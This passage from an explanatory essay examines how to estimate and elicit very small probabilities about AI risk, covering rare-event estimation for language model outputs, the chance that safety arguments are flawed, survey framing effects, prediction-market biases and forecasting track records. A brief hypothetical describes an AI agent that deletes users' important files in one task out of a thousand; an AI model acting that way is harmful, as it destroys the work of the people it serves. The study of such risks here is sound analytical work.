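Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed on the same benchmark that the two approaches tend to err in opposite directions. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high. They added a method that approaches the event in stages, so that a one in a billion event can be reached through nine stages with a one in ten chance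 each. Its estimates centred closer to the true rates but varied more widely. The best choice therefore depends on whether an underestimate would do more harm than a false alarm. They also pointed out that Wu and Hilton had used the true rates to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which a tester facing an unknown risk couldn't do.

In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrained a copy of the model until the event became common, penalizing drift from the original so that a few samples wouldn't dominate the estimate. Their tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation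 used for retraining. The estimates were still rough. For these events in the smaller of the two models, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

The larger model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking hundreds of estimates against known rates would have taken too much sampling on anything bigger. A tester who uses these methods on a leading model therefore has to assume that they work as well there. The methods also measure only how often a model does something in one setup, so a very low estimate may mean little for any other setup.

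### The chance that the argument is wrong

For some risks, nobody can run even a hundred trials. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. After thirty launches without a loss, the loss rate could still be about 10% per launch. To support a loss rate of one in 100,000 from its launch record alone, a space agency would need about 300,000 launches without a loss. Anyone who gives a figure that low for a crewed spacecraft must be relying on an argument about its design.

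A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the event and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given that A is true.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change it. Allowing for a flawed argument matters much less when the estimate is larger, since adding one in a million to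 a probability of 10% makes no practical difference.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. Some flawed papers are never retracted, but arguments in physics may be more reliable than those in medicine.

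The flaw can be in a calculation, a model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

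Estimates of the risk from particle colliders are the most extreme test of this reasoning. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

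The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be alive to observe it. They corrected for this and got an even lower figure, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be small.

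People feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole. Physicists answered with three arguments, each of which could hold even if the previous one failed. Black holes that small should evaporate immediately. Stable ones would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't. If they could lose it quickly, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

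Ord and colleagues considered this much stronger than any single argument, but not strong enough to settle the matter. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives. Since destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. The strange-matter case supports a lower figure, since finding the flaw there did not reveal any danger. The collider's years of operation since then are only weak evidence about which estimate was right, because survival was very likely under all of them.

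*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may imply a figure that low if it is correct, but the overall estimate can't reasonably be that low unless the second term in the formula is also below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can justify that much confidence, because even the chance of having miscopied an equation is higher.

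Uncertainty about an argument that gives a probability of one in a billion will almost always raise the probability rather than lower it, because almost any estimate made without the argument will be higher. Ord and colleagues also applied their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% would still raise the overall probability to about one in ten million.

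The hardest number to choose is P(X | not A), which should be the probability the forecaster would have given X without the argument. Suppose she would have given an AI capability a 3% chance, and a developer then argues that the true chance is one in a million. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, that possibility contributes 1% of 3%, or 0.03%, to her estimate. Her estimate should therefore fall about a hundredfold, but it should still be about 300 times the developer's figure.

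### Should anything go below one percent?

A rule that nobody should give a claim about AI a probability below some minimum, such as 1%, would at least prevent the worst overconfidence, and it would barely worsen forecasters' scores. Narayanan and Kapoor show this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by imagining two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts before the first is 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

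That result depends on the mix of questions. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so the minimum rarely makes a difference. If every claim were improbable, forecasters could detect much sooner that the minimum is too high. For example, a forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated claims and sees none come true already has reason, by the rule of three, to doubt the 1%.

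A fixed minimum also makes probabilities inconsistent when there are many possibilities that exclude one another. Suppose the question is on which day next year an AI system will first pass a particular test. At most one day can be the first, so the probabilities for the 365 days can't add up to more than 100%. With a minimum of 1% each, they add up to at least 365%. A forecaster who treated these probabilities as fair prices for bets that each pay $1 would spend at least $3.65 on a set of bets that could return at most $1.

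If a defender applied the minimum only to the whole claim that some system will pass next year, whether a possibility got the minimum would depend on how the question was worded. That claim is itself part of a larger one, such as the claim that a system will pass this century, and somebody could just as well divide it by company or country.

Lotteries show that someone can doubt an argument for a low probability without setting a minimum on their estimate. Ord and colleagues, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, note that people could not run lotteries if they were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million. Suppose a player holds one of ten million tickets and thinks there is a 1% chance that the draw is rigged. As far as she knows, a rigged draw is equally likely to favour any ticket, so her chance of winning is still one in ten million.

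Doubt about an AI claim is often spread over far fewer possibilities. If an argument that a model lacks a certain capability is wrong, the model either has the capability or lacks it for some other reason. The forecaster's doubt therefore adds much more to the probability than the lottery player's does.

No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Statisticians therefore advise reserving zero for logical contradictions. This is a reason to avoid zero, but not a reason to prefer 1% to one in a million.

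### What justifies a very low number

The simplest justification for a very low estimate is a long record. If three million comparable attempts have all failed, a tester can defend a rate of one in a million. A very specific claim can also deserve a low number because it is one of many possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, such as the claim that a particular lottery ticket will win.

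Without a long record, the best support for a very low estimate is several arguments that don't depend on the same assumptions. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. If the estimate would be 3% when both are wrong, that possibility adds three in a million to the overall probability. But if half of each argument's chance of being wrong comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are wrong rises to about one in 200, which adds 150 in a million, fifty times as much.

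People can also reduce the chance of a flaw in a single argument. Ord and colleagues recommend having others repeat the calculations, checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller and more common events, and having one team look for dangers that another has missed. The tests on rare model outputs follow the second suggestion, since the researchers chose events common enough that they could count them.

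These checks are easier to apply to a finished model that outsiders can use than to one they have only read about. If a forecaster has only one argument against a claim and would give the claim 3% without it, she needs to be more than 99.96% sure that the argument is sound to justify an estimate below one in 100,000.

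## Why do people both dismiss and overweight small probabilities?

A forecaster's choice between 3% and one in 100,000 may depend on how someone asks the question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found an extreme case in a survey it ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The respondents were 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who helped write up the project. When FRI asked for a percentage, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

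FRI then showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Both medians were more than half a million times lower than before, although the examples contained no information about extinction.

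FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the survey which caused the drop. The examples probably had some effect. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, FRI's research director Ezra Karger describes a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger doesn't know whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, "1 in 30 million" works like "almost certainly not" and isn't suitable for a calculation.

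The lower answers aren't necessarily better. As the previous section explains, someone with no strong argument against AI-caused extinction can't justify 1 in 30 million. But the original 2% may not mean much either. Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He recalls Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, calling herself an optimist about AI in an interview and putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

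FRI had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke in 2024. Experts often have settled views, and superforecasters have more practice with odds, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But even a hundredfold drop, far smaller than the one in the survey, would lower the tournament experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 3% to 0.03%.

### How random errors raise an estimate

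Someone estimating a 1% risk can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high, so careless answers tend to pull the average estimate up. Baron and colleagues call this an end-of-scale effect, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show that random error can have this effect even on people who reason correctly. In their model, a person estimates how common an event is by going through remembered episodes and counting those that include it. Each time she checks an episode, there is a small chance d that she misreads it, either missing the event or seeing one that wasn't there. If the event's true share of episodes is p, her average estimate is

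p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The first term is the events she counts correctly, and the second is the episodes without the event that she counts by mistake. If d is 5%, she will report a true 1% as 5.9% on average. Most of that comes from mistakes, because there are 99 episodes without the event for each one with it. She will report a true 0.1% as 5.1%, so her two reports are close even though one risk is ten times the other.

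The best evidence for the model comes from a case where it predicts that errors cancel. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B should equal the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". If noise raises all four estimates by the same amount, the two sums stay equal. Costello and Watts found in two experiments that people's estimates followed this rule closely on average, even though the individual estimates were biased. This would be unlikely if people were ignoring the rules of probability. The same noise could explain why estimates for the parts of a claim often add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

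Nobody has memories of AI systems causing extinction that they could count. Costello and Watts say that misreading memories is only one possible source of noise, so the general idea may still apply, but there is no good way to choose d for a new technology. This makes the formula almost useless for correcting a small estimate. A reported 5.9% implies a true probability of 1% if d is 5%, 2.1% if d is 4%, and less than zero if d is 6%. The model also can't explain a typical answer of 1 in 30 million unless d is extremely small.

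Noise can also make the lowest estimates on a list too low. In *Irrational Exuberance*, James, Radchenko and Rava (2019) simulated credit ratings in which each bond's estimated risk of default was right on average. An investor who bought only the bonds with an estimated risk of 0.1% would have seen 0.4% of them default, because many had low estimates only because the agency had underestimated their risk. A company that rates hundreds of possible AI capabilities and ignores those with the lowest estimates could make the same mistake.

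### Giving a known risk extra weight

People may also know that a risk is 1% and act as if it were higher. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this into prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options, which they introduced in 1979. They inferred from people's choices how much weight each probability received. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, reproduce the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. For a gamble with one prize and probability p, the weight is

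w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Peters and colleagues use a γ of 0.65 to match the 1992 data. The table compares the resulting weights with the average estimates in the noise model when d is 5%.

| True probability | Average estimate with noise | Weight in prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 12% |
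| 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 99% | 94% | 93% |

Someone who used these weights and was otherwise indifferent to risk would pay up to $47 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is $10. They would also pay too much for a lottery ticket. Tversky and Kahneman chose the formula because it fitted their data, not because they had a theory of what produces the curve, so it's a poor guide to how people treat one-in-a-million risks.

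Peters and colleagues don't accept that the extra weight is a mistake. An experimenter knows the odds of a gamble because he set them, but the person choosing may reasonably wonder whether he is telling the truth or whether she has understood the rules. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to estimate the odds from limited experience, which is hardest for rare events. Suppose an event happens in 0.1% of trials and many people each watch 100 trials. About 90% of them will never see it, and about 9% will see it once and might conclude that its probability is 1%, ten times too high. Because estimates from so little experience are unreliable, it can be prudent to assume that rare events are more common than they appear.

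This is a good reason to adjust a raw frequency, as Laplace's rule does, but not a probability that already allows for the uncertainty. The forecaster in the previous section had allowed for a flaw in the developer's argument when she settled on 0.03%, so a manager who treats that figure as 0.3% "to be safe" is counting the same doubt twice.

### What people learn from experience

The 90% of observers who never saw the event are likely to dismiss it. If all observers estimate its probability by counting what they saw, their estimates will be correct on average, but most of the estimates will be zero.

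Psychologists including Ralph Hertwig have found that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the probability and too little when they learn it from experience. Suppose an AI agent deletes important files in one task out of 1,000. After 100 tasks each, about nine in ten users will have lost no important files, and they may stop making backups. A colleague who has never used the agent but has read the figure in a report may refuse to run it on her computer.

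The users could learn more by pooling their records. Fifty users would together have records of 5,000 tasks and about five deletions.

### From zero to alarm

The same person can both dismiss and overweight the same risk. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but overestimate them once asked to think about them. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the answer. The effect makes surveys of small risks hard to interpret. A respondent who says 2% may not have thought about the risk before the survey and may ignore it again afterwards.

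In the earlier example, a company can spend $20 million on a precaution against an AI capability that could cost it $1 billion. If the true risk is 3%, the company should buy the precaution. But the manager has never seen such an attack and says it "won't happen", so she rejects the precaution and would have rejected it even at $1 million.

A few months later, a similar attack shuts down a competitor for a week, and pictures of it are on every news site. The manager now approves $200 million for protection, which would make sense only if the risk were at least 20%. The attack is evidence, and she should raise her estimate. If such an attack was twice as likely if her company is also in danger as if it isn't, her estimate should rise from 3% to about 5.8%, which would justify spending up to $58 million. She approves the rest because of how terrible the attack looked.

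The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. When an outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. A manager can check for this by asking whether she would make the same decision if the risk were ten times smaller or larger. If she would approve the $200 million at both 5.8% and 0.58%, the probability isn't affecting her decision. If, before the attack, she would reject the $1 million precaution at both 0.3% and 3%, she is treating both as zero.

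### The price of a longshot

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to avoid these mistakes. On the American exchange Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 of these contracts and found that cheap ones win far less often than buyers need to break even after fees. In a summary of the paper, Whelan and colleagues report that buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents make very large losses on average. Betting on horse races shows the same pattern, known as the favourite–longshot bias.

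Burgi and colleagues can reproduce the bias with modest disagreement between traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities, so it doesn't require traders to be very irrational. Disagreement matters because the people who buy a longshot are mostly those who think it is underpriced. If traders' estimates for a 2% event range from 0 to 6%, everyone who buys at 4 cents will have overestimated it.

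These results are the opposite of those in the bond simulation, where the lowest estimates were too low. On Kalshi, whatever pushes small probabilities up evidently has a larger effect than selecting the lowest ones.

Other research disputes the cause. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* describes a study of blockchain-based markets in which the longshot bias disappeared from most markets once the researchers adjusted for trading volume and the time left on each contract. In markets on whether a public figure would say a particular phrase, they found that traders overpaid for "yes" whether or not it was the unlikely answer. This distinction hardly matters for most questions about AI capabilities, because "yes" is usually the unlikely answer to a question like "Will a model do this by December?" A bias toward longshots and a bias toward "yes" would both make the price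 of "yes" too high.

Low prices are also harder to correct when the outcome is far away. Suppose a contract costs 3 cents and the true chance is 1%. Someone who bets against it puts up 97 cents and expects to get back 99, a return of about 2% before fees. If the contract takes two years to settle and the exchange pays no interest, they would earn more in a savings account. Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*, reports on a study of 2.24 million resolved markets in which prices behaved more like probabilities as the event approached. A 3-cent price for an AI capability years from now is therefore best read as meaning that the chance is probably no more than 3%.

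### Better ways to ask

Comparing a risk with known rare events changes people's answers, but there is little evidence that it improves them. Karger tried it on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger recalled. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method helps on average, but her revision shows that comparisons can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Since some people pick the lowest number they see, the examples should cover the whole range, and the forecaster should explain why the risk belongs between two of them.

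FRI planned to test such methods. Morris's post proposed checking whether top forecasters give consistent answers about very small probabilities, and whether their answers are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for FRI. Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but that the team had data from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up. FRI doesn't appear to have published the full results.

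Asking for both a percentage and a "1 in X" answer mainly helps show whether a person has a stable opinion. Neither format is always easier to understand. Peters and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that people understand "10 out of 100" more readily than "0.1". But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. Frequencies can also be hard to picture when cases are rare. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked Dutch doctors to imagine 100 patients who had cancer of the oesophagus and certain other characteristics. The doctors found this very hard because the disease is so uncommon in the Netherlands. They were no happier marking a line from 0 to 1, because it gave them so little guidance.

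If a respondent answers 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another, the interviewer should convert both answers to the same format and ask which one the respondent stands by. If the respondent can't choose, neither number should be used as their probability in a decision.

Another suggestion is to rank several risks from most to least likely before giving any a number. Nobody seems to have tested this on small probabilities. Ranking should help people notice contradictions, such as rating an AI-designed pandemic as more likely than a pandemic of any kind. In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggests a similar numerical check. If someone gives a 1% chance of extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics, the interviewer can ask whether they believe natural pandemics account for 80% of that risk. But ranking can't correct the overall level, because a forecaster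 could put ten risks in the right order and still make every one a thousand times too likely.

Paying people for accuracy has better evidence behind it, although not for small probabilities in particular. Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in three equal groups. One group just gave forecasts, another earned money for being close to the eventual outcome, and the third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Paying people to match superforecasters is attractive for distant risks because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but it also rewards people for copying any mistake that superforecasters share.

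### Averaging several judges

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everybody shares. If a thousand people all have the 5% misreading rate from the noise model, their average for a 1% risk will be very close to 5.9%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites two studies in which the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities survived averaging.

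A few extreme answers can also distort an average. The mathematician Roger Cooke has collected decades of expert forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that the errors are "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous errors are common enough to keep the average from stabilizing. Across 49 panels, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. When experts gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached, combining these distributions with equal weights and taking the median cut the mean error to 3.8 times the true value. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions cut it to 2.2 times.

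Cooke (2026) warns in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that adding experts worsens an average of their single-number guesses but improves a combination of their probability distributions.

Averaging probabilities is safer than averaging quantities with no upper limit, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The X in "1 in X" has no upper limit. Suppose 99 judges say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 10. The average of their probabilities is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the one judge. Averaging their values of X gives about 1 in 990,000, so that judge's estimate barely affects the result. The median is 1 in a million. To calculate expected loss, a company that trusts the judges equally should again average the probabilities, but it should first find out whether the hundredth judge knows something the others don't or wrote the wrong number of zeros.

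Cooke's advice also applies to forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Suppose three experts give median dates of 2035, 2040 and 2060. A company can't work out the chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2028 from the average of those dates, 2045. If the experts' full distributions put that chance at 10%, 3% and 0.2%, the average chance is 4.4%, and about three quarters of it comes from the first expert.

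## How good have small-probability forecasts about AI been?

Most of that 4.4% came from the one expert who expects the capability early, so the company would want to know how often experts like her have been right. Some evidence comes from the XPT, a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

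### Four surprises in the same direction

Four of the resolved questions were about AI benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On all four, AI did better than most forecasters expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

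| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on all of them. If a system good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to match the actual results on the other three, the chance of all four outcomes would equal the chance of the gold medal alone, and the results would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The right figure is probably between the two, depending on how closely each group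 thought the outcomes were linked.

Earlier contests also produced forecasts that were too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated it, as did forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts' predictions were even lower than the forecasters', whereas in the XPT the experts' were closer to the results. These contests are good evidence that people have tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but because they disagree on which group did better, they don't show which to trust.

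### Counting the events that didn't happen

A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to each of thirty unrelated events, there is about a 50% chance that at least one happens. Anyone who looks only at the events that happened will think all her low forecasts were mistakes. A critic judging whether 2.3% was reasonable for the Olympiad also has to count the events that got similar forecasts and didn't happen.

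Forecasters made the opposite error on the XPT's climate questions, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

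The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology. The experts' advantage on AI could therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress rather than from a better understanding of AI. Four related benchmarks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

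Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and these experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

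Even so, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This median did not beat the trend rule, but weak evidence suggests it beat the no-change rule.

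When two small-probability forecasts are compared, a "yes" is much stronger evidence about which is better than a "no". For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about 26 unrelated questions with the same forecasts and the answer "no" to cancel out one "yes".

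### Too slow on tests, too fast in the laboratory

Forecasts about AI and biology have missed in both directions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test mentioned earlier. Most expected this to happen after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the study's milestones, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

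*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a virology test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The forecast dates were clearly too late, but median dates alone aren't enough to score the forecasts, because a scoring rule uses the probability people gave to AI passing by April 2025.

The experts had also said that if AI matched the virologists, they would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, FRI surveyed another group of 77 people about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. The group's median estimate was 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people will revise their estimates as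 much as they said they would, though it doesn't prove that anyone went back on a forecast, because the groups were different.

The same 77 people made the opposite error about practical laboratory work. In a trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had LLMs from mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the results with forecasts of how many people would complete all three tasks.

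| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Access to LLMs made no statistically significant difference. Chance is a poor explanation for the forecasting error. If the two groups were about equal in size, about four people with LLMs completed the tasks, while the 27% forecast implied about 21.

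This time the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. The virologists' ranking is uncertain because the survey included only 17 of them. FRI's analysis suggests that the order of the groups is fairly robust, though the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The errors may have gone in opposite directions because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a novice do it. A forecaster who concluded from the benchmarks that AI always beats expectations would have been even further off on the trial. Forecasters should keep separate records for their forecasts of test scores and their forecasts of what people achieve with AI.

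After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their expectations. Their median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, so these forecasts could be too low if newer models are much better at guiding people through practical work.

### Does accuracy carry over to larger risks?

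In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so a forecaster's record on benchmarks didn't show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe.

The biology survey's results were similar. The 15 respondents who had forecast the laboratory trial most accurately gave a median estimate of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so relying only on this group would still leave estimates that differ by a factor of more than 70.

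Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the XPT did little to reduce such differences. Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed their forecasts much, despite incentives to persuade others. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that people search more freely for evidence that supports their views when no result will soon prove them wrong.

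Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because of who makes them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that concern about existential risk is common among forecasters. If these views led people to exaggerate everything about AI, their benchmark forecasts should have been too high, but they were too low. People could still have a narrower bias, underestimating AI's abilities while exaggerating the chance that it causes extinction.

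There is one much longer record of forecasts about unlikely events, though none concern AI. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists to estimate the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Once 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

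Over 25 years, about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved "yes". Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than non-specialists. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a rule that always forecast the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists. People can therefore forecast fairly rare events with some skill over long periods, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee it.

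The study can't show whether anyone was good at assigning probabilities below 10%. Its scale went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and forecasters were told to answer zero if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%, so a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 4% chance both became zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists gave 5% on average and the others 13%. Nobody used one in the next 25 years, and the average logarithmic penalty on the 10- and 25-year questions was 0.09 for the specialists and 0.21 for the others. If somebody had used one in the first ten years, the specialists' penalty would have been 3.21 and the others' 2.63, so the specialists would have had the worse record with the same forecasts.

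### How many forecasts would it take?

One event would matter less with enough questions. In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, described earlier, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An accurate forecaster reports them exactly, while a cautious one reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* estimates that the accurate forecaster needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, compared with a trillion for the Brier score.

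The smaller number, 0.000025, is the accurate forecaster's average gain per question. It is about ε²/4, where ε is the 1% minimum. Only a share ε of the questions have a true probability below the minimum, and on those questions the minimum adds about ε/4 to the cautious forecaster's expected penalty.

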